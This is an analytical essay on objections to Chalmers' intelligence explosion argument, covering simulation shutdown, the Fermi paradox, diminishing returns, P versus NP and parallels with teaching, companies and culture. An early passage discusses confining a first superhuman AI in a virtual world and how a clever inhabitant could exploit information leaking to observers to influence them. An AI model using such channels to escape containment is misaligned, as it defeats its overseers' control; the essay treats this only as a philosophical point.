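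The simulation route combines Chalmers' premises with further ones about what superintelligences want, who is conscious and how our evidence compares with that of simulated people. The result is surprising, but it doesn't show that Chalmers' premises lead to something false. Even someone who is certain that we are not simulated can reject one of the added premises and keep Chalmers' argument unchanged.

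### Would the simulators destroy us?

The doom predicted in steps 7 and 8 matters more to Chalmers, because if Prinz is right about it, there will be no AI++ in our world. Chalmers replies that the great majority of simulations will probably be unobserved. People who run simulations today often start a large batch, leave it overnight and gather the statistics in the morning, and he expects superintelligent scientists to do the same on a bigger scale.

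In his 2010 paper, Chalmers had discussed building the first AI+ inside a virtual world so that it couldn't affect ours. Observing such a world weakens this protection because it lets information leak out, and a clever enough inhabitant might use that channel to influence the observer. If nobody observes the world, that channel is closed. Chalmers adds that superintelligent beings may be able to devise mechanisms to prevent leaks from unobserved simulations. An AI++ inside one would then pose little danger to them, and they would have no need to destroy it.

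*Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019), a post on Slate Star Codex, argues instead that beings who can simulate billions of people have almost no labour costs, so they have no excuse for leaving a simulation unmonitored. A reader commented that he had run hundreds of thousands of simulations in graduate school and scrapped most of them. He didn't think a simulator would follow every simulation in real time, but said she might include a few automatic tests to catch problems early.

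Automatic tests are a problem for Chalmers. If the simulators fear a simulated AI++, they can write a program that stops any run in which intelligence passes a certain level. The inhabitants would then be doomed even though nobody was observing them. His reply therefore depends on the anti-leakage mechanisms, which would remove the motive for stopping the run, and not on the lack of observers. The overnight batch he imagines raises another problem, because the scientists may not need the simulation after they collect their statistics in the morning.

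Whether the simulators would stop a run just before AI++ depends on why they started it. Prinz's objection requires them to value the simulation enough to create it but not enough to accept any risk from letting it continue. That is possible, but some plausible motives would lead them to let it continue. For example, they might want to find out how intelligence explosions go, which they couldn't do if they stopped every run before the explosion.

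*Our Reality*, an internet forum post whose author accepts much the same conclusion as Prinz, gives an example. The author thinks we are probably in a simulation run by a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI that cares only about making paperclips. Such an AI would expect to meet other superintelligences one day, so it would simulate young civilisations like ours to learn what kinds they produce. To find out, it would have to let each simulation run until a superintelligence appeared. We might well be doomed after that, since a paperclip maximizer has no reason to keep us, but we would already have had our intelligence explosion, which is the opposite of Prinz's step 8.

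Other writers have raised the prospect of doom without assuming that the simulators fear anyone. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, Greene considers the possibility that the simulators would shut us down because of our own simulation technology or our experiments to find out whether we are simulated. Greene notes that in 2002 Bostrom listed shutdown as the third most probable cause of human extinction. Motherboard's *Why You Don’t Want to Live in a Simulation* concludes that people who think they are simulated should consider doom very likely.

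The risk is greater for simulations inside simulations. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, puts an unsimulated civilisation at level 0, its simulations at level 1, simulations run inside those at level 2, and so on. A world at level 5 ends if anyone stops it or any of the four simulations that contain it. If each of those five has a 1% chance of being stopped in a given year, the world at level 5 has about a 4.9% chance of ending that year.

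Being many levels deep in nested simulations could also stop an intelligence explosion without killing anyone. In Kipping's account, each level has less computing power than the one above it, until there is too little to simulate conscious beings. An AI++ might need about as much computing power as simulating such beings does. If so, machines in a world near the bottom would stop improving for lack of resources, and life would otherwise go on as before.

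Chalmers also points out that he predicts AI++ only absent defeaters, which include catastrophes and a lack of resources. If simulators, a virus or a nuclear war destroyed us, that would not refute his claim. He says that he is "happy enough" with this limited conclusion.

This reply correctly defends the argument's validity, but it limits how much anyone can learn about the future from the conclusion. Suppose we have a 99.9% chance of being simulated, and simulators stop nine runs in ten before AI++. Then, even if everything else in Chalmers' argument is certain, we have only about a 10% chance of reaching AI++. Prinz would then have proved Chalmers' forecast wrong without refuting any of his premises.

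### The silent sky

One can argue more simply, without simulations, that the explosion should already have happened. The Milky Way contains more than a hundred billion stars, and many of its planets are billions of years older than Earth. If other civilisations have reached our stage, some probably did so millions of years ago. Chalmers allows a few centuries to get from our stage to AI++, so they would have had thousands of times as long as they needed. A machine travelling at 1% of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about ten million years, yet astronomers see no sign of superintelligence anywhere.

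This is a version of the question "Where is everybody?", which the physicist Enrico Fermi is supposed to have asked over lunch in 1950. We can check this version's conclusion by looking at the sky, but checking Prinz's would require looking outside a simulation, which we can't do.

The silence rules out less than it seems to. Let *k* be the number of other civilisations that reached our stage early enough, and near enough, for us to see what became of them. Let *p* be the chance that any one of them becomes a visible AI++. The probability that we see nothing is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If *k* is 1,000 and *p* is 1%, that is about 0.004%, so the silence would be very strong evidence against that pair of values. If *k* is 1,000 and *p* is 0.1%, it is about 37%, which is unremarkable. If *k* is zero, we are certain to see nothing, whatever *p* is. So the silence is evidence that *k* and *p* are not both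 large, but we can't tell from it which of them is small.

Chalmers needs *p* to be reasonably large, at least when nothing interferes. He can say that *k* is small because intelligent life is very rare. The fact that intelligence evolved here, on the only planet we know well, may be only very weak evidence against a small *k*, because of the selection effect that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012).

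The easier it was for evolution to produce intelligence, the better Chalmers' argument from evolution works, but the more alien civilisations there should be. Someone who explains why we have found no sign of them by saying that intelligence evolved here through an astonishing stroke of luck gives up most of the support this argument provides. The argument from brain emulation doesn't have this problem, since engineers can copy a brain however unlikely it was that brains would evolve. The absence of any sign of other civilisations is therefore a further reason to give emulation the main role, as Chalmers did in 2012.

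How much we can infer from our existence depends on a disputed rule of reasoning. Under the self-indication assumption, the fact that you exist favours hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to how many more there are. Chalmers is "fairly sympathetic" to this assumption, and it makes him more confident that intelligence evolves easily. Under a rival rule, extra observers don't count in a hypothesis's favour, because our existence is unsurprising on any hypothesis that guarantees at least one civilisation like ours.

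The choice makes an enormous difference to what the silence shows. Suppose that there are either 1,000 other civilisations within view or none, and that the chance of a civilisation becoming a visible AI++ is either 50% or 0.01%. Give the four combinations equal probability at first. After we take the silence into account, they look like this:

| Other civilisations | Chance that each becomes a visible AI++ | Probability of silence | Probability afterwards, no bonus for observers | Probability afterwards, self-indication |
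| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 50% | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 90% | 31% | 99.8% |
| None | 50% | 100% | 34% | 0.1% |
| None | 0.01% | 100% | 34% | 0.1% |

The probability that civilisations like ours have a 50% chance falls from a half to about a third without the bonus, and to roughly one in a thousand with it. The self-indication assumption makes it nearly certain that there are many civilisations, and since we see nothing, hardly any of them can have become a visible AI++. So the assumption that rescues Chalmers' evolutionary argument also strengthens the case that something usually prevents or hides an explosion.

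Shulman and Bostrom also looked for evidence that selection effects don't bias. Octopuses are clever, and their line separated from ours long before either had much of a brain. Observers like us had to have intelligent ancestors, but octopuses didn't have to be intelligent for us to exist. Chalmers agrees that such cases are evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom concluded, in Awret's summary, that the evolution of human-level intelligence on an Earth-like planet is not exceedingly improbable.

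That raises *k*, though perhaps not by much. Octopuses and people both descend from animals that already had complex cells and simple nerves, so if life or complex cells were the unlikely part, octopuses are no evidence that it was common. Octopuses haven't built radio telescopes, so the last step to a civilisation could also be rare.

A defender of Chalmers can also accept that there are many AI++ systems but deny that we would notice them. Intelligence, as Chalmers defines it, doesn't imply spreading across a galaxy. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter, another contributor to the symposium, suggested that an outsider might miss a singularity altogether because, as Awret explains, maximally compressed information looks like random noise. This would explain why we haven't overheard any of these systems, but it is a less convincing explanation of why none has built anything large enough for us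 to see. One superintelligence may well prefer not to expand, but if there have been thousands, all of them must have made the same choice.

The remaining explanation is that defeaters are common. The economist Robin Hanson used the term "great filter" for whatever stops dead matter from becoming a visible, spreading civilisation. The filter could lie behind us, in the origin of life or of complex cells, or ahead of us. Nick Bostrom, in his episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, discusses a great filter that stops civilisations before they reach technological maturity. If the filter is ahead, the ordinary catastrophes on Prinz's list are candidates, and Chalmers' premises could all be true even though almost no civilisation reaches AI++. An AI++ that wipes out its makers is a much weaker candidate, because the AI++ itself would still be visible to us.

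## Where does the step-by-step argument start?

A simpler version of the objection is about Earth, rather than the other worlds in Prinz's objection or the other planets in Fermi's question. If the step in Chalmers' proof by induction is that any intelligent being can create a more intelligent one, the first case could be any human who ever lived, or an ape, and the chain should have started long ago.

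Suppose parents always had children 10% more intelligent than themselves. At 25 years per generation, 49 generations have passed since 801, so people today would be over a hundred times as intelligent as people were then. They aren't, so the step is false if it covers every way one intelligent being can produce another.

An argument that relied on this universal step would prove too much in the strict sense, because its premise would lead to a false conclusion. Chalmers' step is narrower, partly because of how his argument begins.

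### Outdoing your maker

The proportionality thesis leads to a machine better than AI₁ only because AI₁'s creator, AI₀, has already made something better than itself.

Without that first success, the thesis could be true and still not lead to an intelligence explosion. If the best machine any designer can make is half as intelligent as the designer, then a designer who is 10% more intelligent can make a machine that is 10% more intelligent, as the thesis requires. But each machine will be less intelligent than its maker, so the chain will die out.

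One rule can even produce an explosion from one starting point and a collapse from another. Set human intelligence at 100, and suppose that a designer with intelligence *x* can at best make a system with intelligence *x*²/100. A designer who is 10% more intelligent makes systems that are 21% more intelligent, so the thesis holds with room to spare. Five generations then go like this:

| First designer | 1st creation | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
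| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 81 | 66 | 43 | 19 | 3 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 110 | 121 | 146 | 214 | 459 | 2,111 |

The rule is invented, but it shows that apes could have failed to start a chain even if the proportionality thesis is true of them.

Chalmers states the starting condition explicitly in his formal version. A capacity amplifies itself "relative to" a system only if that system can create another with more of the capacity, and if the gains keep pace from there on. His premise is that some capacity amplifies itself relative to *us*. If people can't create anything more intelligent than themselves, he calls this a "failure of takeoff" and counts it among the ways his argument could fail.

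Chalmers does allow that a chain could start lower, because a program far below the human level in most respects might still be good at improving itself. His example is the "Gödel machine" of the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, a program that rewrites its own code when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Nobody had implemented one when Chalmers wrote in 2010.

The AI researcher Igor Aleksander denied that people can currently start a chain. In Awret's summary, he held that for the foreseeable future we will not be able to design machines that design machines as well as we do, partly because he thought that designing something more intelligent than ourselves would require complete knowledge of how our own minds work. Chalmers replied that engineers could copy a brain by brute force without much theory, and work out the theory later by experimenting on the copy. He added that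 artificial evolution and machine learning might reach intelligence by a route quite unlike ours.

### Why did nobody start it in the Stone Age?

Human brains have been roughly the same for tens of thousands of years, but Stone Age people couldn't have designed computers because they lacked the knowledge and tools. What someone can design therefore depends on more than their intelligence.

Chalmers assumes that someone who has a capacity will use it if they are sufficiently motivated and circumstances are reasonably favourable. So he could say either that Stone Age people had the capacity to create AI but their circumstances were a defeater, or that they didn't have the capacity. He admits that the line between these is blurry, and thinks it doesn't matter much for his purposes.

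If ignorance is a defeater, then a chain can be ready to start, "absent defeaters", and still not start for 50,000 years, which makes "soon after" almost worthless as a prediction. Chalmers would do better to say that Stone Age people lacked the capacity. But then a designer's capacity depends on accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence, so a machine slightly more intelligent than we are might also have to wait while knowledge accumulates.

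The wait should be shorter for the machine, at least at first, because AI₁ can learn the existing method of making systems like it without rediscovering it. This helps much less once the easy improvements to the method run out and the next one requires slow experiments.

It also explains why a human-level machine might lead to something better when thousands of years of human-level people did not. In Chalmers's step from AI to AI+, people can make the improvements themselves, because they now have a method that produces intelligence and that they can easily improve. The machine doesn't need to be a better designer than they are.

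The machines could help simply by being numerous. In the online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a defence of the intelligence explosion, one participant imagined an excellent engineer called Ava. A company that keeps hiring engineers from a fixed pool of talent has to accept worse ones, but every copy of a digital Ava would be as good as the original. Another participant agreed that a few copies would raise output roughly in proportion, but expected diminishing returns if the company kept copying her.

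### Children, evolution and machines

Chalmers excludes ordinary parenthood because it is not obviously an extendible method. The underlying reason is that parents don't use their intelligence to design their children. Two geneticists conceive a child the same way as anyone else, without using what they know about genetics. Their child may well be more intelligent than either of them, as AI₁ is more intelligent than its creator. But that child won't be any better at designing intelligent children, and the children of unusually intelligent people are, on average, closer to the population mean than their parents are. Programmers who learn more about programming, by contrast, can use what they have learned in the next program.

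Chalmers thinks that genetic engineering might make human reproduction extendible, and that drugs, surgery or brain implants might start a separate chain in which enhanced people discover enhancements that we could not. He expects such a chain to be at best the first stage of an explosion, because biological tissue is slow and the brain's architecture may limit how far anyone can improve it.

Evolution is a more awkward case, since it produced people from much less intelligent animals. In a footnote, Chalmers concedes that it might count as an indirect example of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones. He sets it aside by stipulating, without argument, that he means "creation" in a more direct sense.

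Natural selection improved brains the same way it improved fur and leaves, without relying on anyone's intelligence. If an animal was a little more intelligent than its parents, that generally didn't make selection any better at producing intelligence.

Even if we count evolution as creation, it isn't clear that anything false follows, because the chain from early animals through human beings to AI++ may just be unfinished. The claim that each stage comes "soon after" the one before would be false, but Chalmers expects speed because AI+ will run on very fast hardware, which no animal does. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the research organisation Forethought, emphasises how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes. Growth can't head towards infinity at a definite date unless this time rapidly approaches zero. It never will for people, because pregnancy takes nine months regardless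 of the parents' intelligence.

The history of the brain may still be evidence about machines. *New report*, which announces Yudkowsky's paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives a sample of his ideas: our ancestors' brains grew as they evolved, which he takes as evidence that extra brain tissue was becoming more useful to them, presumably because the brain's wiring had improved. If so, one improvement to a mind can make further improvements more worthwhile. That supports part of what Chalmers needs, but not the claim that more intelligent designers make more intelligent things, because none of our ancestors designed their own brains.

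### Is the restriction argued for?

Chalmers restricts the step to a certain class of systems. Such a restriction can be a mere excuse, like the exception for natural needs that Juthe considered in the debate about internet surveillance. But this one has an independent reason. A designer's intelligence contributes to the design of machines but almost nothing to the conception of children, and we would have to draw that distinction even if nobody had worried about proving too much.

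But a good reason for leaving children out of the class gives no reason to think the class has any members. Chalmers supports the thesis mainly with an example. He writes that even among humans, fairly small differences in design capacity seem to make a large difference to what people design. For instance, he says the difference between Alan Turing and an average person led to the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance".

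Thorstad objects that this example comes from a single, very early moment in the history of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries. So it can't show that the gains would continue through a long series of improvements. He also objects that using it this way means confusing intelligence with design capacity, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still couldn't have done what he did. Chalmers can reply that his argument works just as well with design capacity in place of intelligence. Thorstad answers that it isn't obvious that the machines Turing designed could design anything.

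This last objection is the most damaging. The example shows that a good designer can make something important, but it gives no reason to think that the designer's creation will also be a good designer. A chain requires machines that are better at designing machines, so a computer that could only calculate would have ended it at the first step, however much it changed the world.

Chalmers can't avoid these doubts by restricting the thesis to machines. The first comparison in his proof is between AI₁ and its creator, who may be human, so the class has to include people as designers even though it excludes the making of people. If he dropped that comparison and simply assumed that every machine of the right type can produce a better one, he would be assuming the step itself and would no longer have an argument for it.

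His other reasons are that programmers can improve nearly every program and that evolution is unlikely to have stopped near the limit. These are good reasons to expect a few steps beyond the human level, but weaker reasons to expect fifty.

### What if the gains shrink?

McDermott's objection that ever smaller gains can approach a limit comes from his *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* (2012). Chalmers' reply, that his proof requires every gain to be at least δ, settles the question of validity and no other. Defining AI₂ as a machine that is better than AI₁ by at least δ does nothing to make such a machine possible. Whether it is possible depends on the proportionality thesis, and in particular on how quickly the gains shrink. Here are four possible patterns, with each gain as a percentage of the previous machine's intelligence:

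| Gain in each generation | Eventual limit | Generations to pass a hundredfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 10% | None | 49 |
| 10%, 9.9%, 9.8%... (each gain is 1% smaller than the one before) | About 17,000 times the starting level | 65 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%... (10% divided by the number of the generation) | None | About 60 billion billion |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%... (each gain is half the one before) | About 1.2 times the starting level | Never |

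In the second row, returns diminish from the start and there is a limit, but the machines still reach AI++ (taken as a hundredfold increase) only 16 generations later than they would with constant gains. In the third row there is no limit, but nobody will ever see the result. So establishing whether there is a limit isn't enough to settle whether Chalmers is right.

Chalmers' proof works for the second row with a smaller δ. The 65th gain is still more than 5%, so if δ is 5%, the premise holds for as long as he needs it. He explicitly allows restricting the premise to one value of δ and a limited number of generations, such as a hundred. No value of δ makes the proof work for the last row, because the gains add up to too little.

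Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious "structural obstacle", his term for anything that would prevent intelligence from amplifying itself. He thinks that if anything the gains might grow, since a 10% increase in intelligence is likely to bring all sorts of breakthroughs. He also distinguishes hill-climbing, in which a designer makes only small changes that each bring an improvement, from "hill-leaping", in which the designer sees a promising but very different kind of design and goes straight to it. Hill-climbing stops when no small change would improve the design, even if a very different design would be better. More intelligent designers might be able to spot and reach designs that differ more from their current one. That would help them get past a dead end, but we still wouldn't know how much better the other designs could be.

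If intelligence does stop rising, greater speed might partly make up for it. Chalmers imagines a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses did in five years. He says such a being would be at least as far above us as we are above a dog, even if not as far as we are above a mouse. But by his definitions, extra speed isn't extra intelligence, so this would be a substitute for the explosion he set out to prove.

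Which row of the table is closest to the truth depends partly on how much improvement AI research yields for a given effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from measurements that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. By 2012 hardly anyone in the debate had discussed the size of these returns. Chalmers complained that his commentators had neglected the proportionality thesis, but this is slightly unfair to Aleksander, who, according to Awret, argued that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design capacity. Chalmers' reply to Aleksander doesn't address this argument.

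### A theorem about extendible methods

McDermott also raised a more technical objection in *Theorem (informal statement)* (2012), claiming that no method is extendible in Chalmers' sense unless P = NP.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly *check* a proposed solution. One example is whether a salesman can visit every city on a list within a given distance. It is easy to add up the length of a proposed route, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds a short enough route for every long list. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different. If they are right and McDermott's theorem is correct, there are no extendible methods.

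Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who defended the idea of an intelligence explosion, accepted that P and NP are probably different. They replied that McDermott had set the standard too high. His formal version requires each improved program to quickly solve every problem up to a certain size in one of the hardest classes in NP, and that size increases with every improvement. An intelligence explosion requires only that programs come to vastly outperform people, who can't solve all those problems either. For example, a machine that always found routes within 1% of the shortest would be a superb route planner, even if it never learned to find the shortest. Muehlhauser later reported that McDermott agreed with this rebuttal.

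McDermott's theorem addresses the wrong part of the argument. Chalmers uses extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+, and he expects later machines to invent new methods.

### No date, and no inevitability

The restricted step is the claim that if a machine of the right type exists, a better one will follow. This was as true or false in 1500 as it is now, but no such machine existed then, so the absence of an explosion is no evidence against it. The objection that the explosion should already have happened therefore refutes the universal step but not the restricted one.

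Chalmers's chain of steps can't by itself predict anything about the future, for the same reason that it can't be wrong about the past. His dates depend on his separate arguments for AI and AI+. Someone who accepts every later step can still believe that the first machine is a thousand years away.

The phrase "absent defeaters" weakens the prediction further. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in New York in 2009 and criticized the phrase on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009). When someone asked what a defeater was, Chalmers "pretty much said" that it was any obstacle to the development of AI, whether from people or nature. Pigliucci wrote that the whole argument then amounts to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)". One of his readers joked that if you extend the curve of racing cyclists' speeds over the last century, they will one day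 pedal through the sound barrier, absent defeaters.

In Chalmers' article, which came out the following year, a defeater only stops systems from using a capacity they have. If it were anything that gets in the way, Pigliucci would be right and the joke would hold too. But cyclists can't ride at the speed of sound even on a perfect day with every reason to try, so what stops them isn't a defeater, and "absent defeaters, they will" is false. The claim about AI++ could be false in the same way. If well-supplied machines tried hard to design better ones and failed, no defeater would explain the failure, and Chalmers would be wrong.

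Pigliucci also asked for a classification of defeaters. The article provides one, dividing them into circumstances and motives. Chalmers has some reasons to think that attempts to prevent AI would fail. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the US government would not try to stop AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. But he did not conclude that defeaters are improbable.

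Pigliucci's complaint is still partly right. Chalmers says that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was never there. He also notes that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of something, such as energy. If machines stopped improving just above the human level for lack of energy, a defender could call that a defeater and say that the argument was right. The prediction is firm only to the extent that we decide in advance which shortages count as defeaters.

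An outcome that follows only "absent defeaters" is not inevitable, and a longer chain has more chances to break. A chain of 49 generations has a 61% chance of reaching the end if the chance of a defeater in each generation is 1%, but only an 8% chance if it is 5%. Several independent projects would improve the odds, since only one has to succeed. If ten projects each had an 8% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds would be about 57%. But a world war or an effective worldwide ban would stop all ten at once.

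## Does the same reasoning predict explosions in teaching, companies and culture?

Chalmers can leave parents out of his argument because they don't use their intelligence to design their children, but that reason doesn't rule out teachers, who use their skill at teaching to train new teachers. Similarly, engineers use computer chips to design better chips, and scientists use old discoveries to make new ones. If a loop like this were enough for an explosion, we should already have seen explosions in teaching, chips and science.

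### Teachers who train better teachers

At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher remarked that what is true of designing machines may also be true of teaching people. Chalmers turned this into a parallel argument that follows Good's passage almost word for word. In this version, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers. There would then "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion, which would leave the results of today's education far behind.

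People have been training teachers for thousands of years, and there has been no explosion in teaching ability. A superteacher only has to be better than every other living teacher, so there is a new one whenever somebody becomes the best teacher in the world. The lack of an explosion therefore can't be explained by saying that nobody has trained a superteacher yet. Good could object that this definition makes the first step too easy, because his machine has to *far* surpass people, but Chalmers can't, because his AI+ only has to be more intelligent than the most intelligent human.

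Chalmers' repair of Good's argument also applies to teachers. If ordinary teachers trained the superteacher, and she is better than they are at training teachers, she should be able to train someone better than herself. But her ability doesn't come only from her training. A mediocre violin teacher may have one brilliant pupil in forty years, and that pupil may never have an equally gifted pupil of her own, however well she teaches. Machines are different, because engineers who have built a good one can build another like it.

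Chalmers doubts that any simple extension of ordinary teacher training would produce a superteacher. He also doubts that the proportionality thesis applies. A teacher who is 10% better than another doesn't necessarily have pupils who are 10% better, and the brain's limited capacity may make diminishing returns inevitable at extraordinary levels.

Suppose that nobody with a human brain can teach more than twice as well as today's best teacher, and that each pupil gets halfway from their teacher's level to that limit. If today's best teacher is rated 1, successive teachers reach 1.5, 1.75, 1.88 and 1.94. The gains shrink from 50% for the first to about 3% for the fourth, although the first looks like the start of an explosion.

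Chalmers adds that a believer in the intelligence explosion can argue that designing AI differs from teaching in these respects. The believer can fairly cite the limits of the brain as one difference, but needs evidence that the proportionality thesis holds for machines before citing it as another.

### Rising IQ scores and growing culture

In the symposium, the economist Robin Hanson accepted Chalmers' conclusion but complained that it was too weak to matter, because other kinds of growth would lead to the same outcome anyway. He pointed to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores of about three points per decade, and to the growth of culture and the economy.

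Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the time limits. At three points a decade, IQ would rise 90 points in 300 years, which Chalmers thinks would get people to AI+ at best. This seems about right. IQ tests are scaled so that 15 points is one standard deviation, so 90 points is six. If scores followed the bell curve that far, the average person in three centuries would match someone who is one in a billion today. That would be an astonishing gain, but smaller than the gap between mice and us.

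The Flynn effect is also a weak parallel to Chalmers' reasoning, because nothing suggests that higher scores make the next rise larger.

Culture is a better parallel. Hanson measures the abilities of a whole civilisation, and he thinks that for many mental tasks we are already as far beyond our ancestors of 100,000 years ago as they were beyond a mouse. If he is right, the reasoning about culture reaches a true conclusion, because a long chain of small improvements did produce an enormous one, though slowly. If we assume a hundredfold increase and 25-year generations, the average gain was about 0.12% per generation. At that pace, another 300 years would add 1.4%.

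Chalmers objects that Hanson gives no argument for the enormous speed-up needed to fit such an increase into a few centuries. That is not quite fair, because Hanson pointed out that growth has sped up before. By his figures, the forager population doubled about every 100,000 years and the farming population about every 1,000 years, while the world economy has doubled about every 15 years over the last century. At that rate, 300 years allows 20 doublings, or a millionfold increase, without any further speed-up.

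Hanson needs a reason to think that a civilisation's intelligence grows as fast as its economy. An economy can double because twice as many people are doing the same work, but that doesn't make the civilisation twice as intelligent.

### Is intelligence one thing that can be improved?

Hanson also wrote parodies of the intelligence explosion. In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), a blog post collected in *Our Future*, someone discovers the basics of a theory of betterness and uses it to improve his health, wealth, work habits and, above all, the theory itself. After several rounds he can start a better business, win elections or raise a better army, and soon he owns or rules the world.

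Nobody worries about this, because "better" is mostly a word for whatever we want, and we have little reason to expect one powerful theory of how to get all of it. Hanson thinks the same is true of "intelligent". When we call a person, a machine or a company intelligent, we mean that they are good at many useful mental tasks, and improving many abilities at once is usually slow. He allows an exception for removing an obstacle. If a drug has left someone barely able to think, taking them off it will restore many abilities together.

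An earlier post, *Is The City-ularity Near?* (2010), describes someone who works out a deep theory of how cities create value and uses it to design a city where everybody wants to live. The profits pay for a better theory, then for better cities and finally for a war machine. Hanson says we don't believe this story because making cities work is mostly a matter of getting lots of details right. Minds, too, are full of parts that depend on one another, so he expects people to improve them gradually.

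Both parodies are aimed at the idea that a single project would overtake the rest of the world within days or weeks, which is narrower than Chalmers' conclusion. Hanson doesn't rule out very fast growth spread across many projects. In *Our Future* he estimates that an economy run by AI might double every month.

Chalmers can also answer the betterness parody by pointing out that programming ability can be used to improve itself, while a better haircut doesn't help anyone work on a theory of betterness. But his argument needs other abilities to rise along with programming, and Hanson's doubt applies to that claim.

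François Chollet, who created the deep learning software Keras, went further than Hanson in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) the same year. He replied that the theorem covers worlds without any patterns, whereas our world has many.

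His example is predicting the tosses of a coin that may be biased. One method is always to give heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others. Another is Laplace's rule of succession. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the next toss a probability of heads of

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at 151/227, or about 67%. It soon predicts well for a coin with any bias, so it is more general. But if the tosses go heads, tails, tails, over and over, someone using the rule will learn only that a third of them are heads. A person will spot the pattern, so human intelligence is more general still.

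Yudkowsky is right that some problem-solvers are more general than others, and that is enough to answer Chollet's theorem. But it doesn't answer Hanson, who can agree that people are more general than Laplace's rule and say this is because we have thousands of separate abilities.

### Companies that design their own tools

In 2013, a blogger on the economics website Econlib agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. He wrote that we can imagine someone smart enough to keep making himself smarter, but observation teaches us more about the world than imagination does.

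In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science fiction writer Ramez Naam points out that corporations are already far more intelligent than any human and are trying to become more so. His favourite example is Intel, where tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores work on designing better processors. The new processors run the software that engineers use to design the next ones. This loop has helped to drive Moore's law, but the time per doubling has stayed roughly constant.

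Naam argues against Vinge's idea that each more intelligent entity will create the next one in less time than the last. Intel is a good counterexample to that idea but a poor one to Chalmers's argument, because anything that doubles at regular intervals grows exponentially. If machine intelligence doubled every two years, it would increase a hundredfold in just over 13 years.

Intel's engineers can use faster chips to design the next ones, but this loop improves chips rather than companies. A processor that is twice as fast saves the engineers some time, but it doesn't make them twice as good at designing processors. Such a loop may keep going only because people also put in more money and effort.

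Naam also argues more generally that the difficulty of many real problems grows faster than their size. Suppose that making a machine twice as intelligent takes four times as much thinking, and that a team with a combined intelligence of 1 builds a machine with an intelligence of 2. In the same amount of time, a designer with intelligence *y* can then build a machine with an intelligence of 2√*y*. If each machine designs the next, the second is about 40% more intelligent than the first, the third is about 19% more intelligent than the second, and intelligence never passes 4, twice the first machine's level.

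The calculation is correct, but Naam keeps the time and the number of designers fixed. If the amount of computer time spent on each design doubles every generation, and the extra time is as useful as extra intelligence, the results are very different:

| Generation | Same computer time for every design | Twice as much computer time for each new design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
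| 3 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 32 |

So a problem's difficulty can grow much faster than linearly without preventing an explosion, as long as resources grow fast enough. Even with fixed resources, the limit on intelligence can be high. If the required thinking grows as intelligence to the power 1.1 instead of 2, the limit is about 2,000 times the team's level, and the tenth machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the team.

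Naam's most serious objection to Chalmers is that building a machine more intelligent than any one person may take hundreds of thousands of people, counting everyone who contributed to the hardware. The first such machine won't be more intelligent than all its creators combined.

In Chalmers' proof, AI₁ has to be more intelligent than its creator, AI₀. AI+ meets this condition by definition if AI₀ is a single programmer. But if AI₀ is a whole industry, a machine slightly more intelligent than Einstein is far from meeting it, so the proof fails at its first step.

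The obvious reply is that people can make 100,000 copies of the machine. Yudkowsky also replies that groups are much less intelligent than their size suggests. He cites a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who coordinated online and were led by four chess masters. According to MIRI's reply, this shows that beating a thousand brains doesn't require a thousand times the processing power of one brain.

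That is true of chess, where one person can think about the entire position, but a few thousand ordinary engineers can design a modern processor, which Kasparov could not have done alone. Yudkowsky's reply also weakens the other reply, because if brains work badly in groups, copies of a machine might too. He blames the slowness of human speech. Machines could certainly exchange data faster, but it is a guess that this would remove most of the problem.

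### Is scientific progress linear?

Chollet's 2017 essay also makes the broadest parallel argument. He claims self-improving systems are everywhere. People use robots to manufacture better robots, rulers use their empires to conquer more territory, and investors use their money to make more. Civilisation has been improving its ability to solve problems for thousands of years, and in his view this has brought only linear progress. He thinks physicists achieved about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.

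Chollet had explained this view in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). The number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900 and then grew roughly tenfold every 50 years, yet he saw no such growth in their discoveries. He argued that the first people in a field make the discoveries that are both important and easy.

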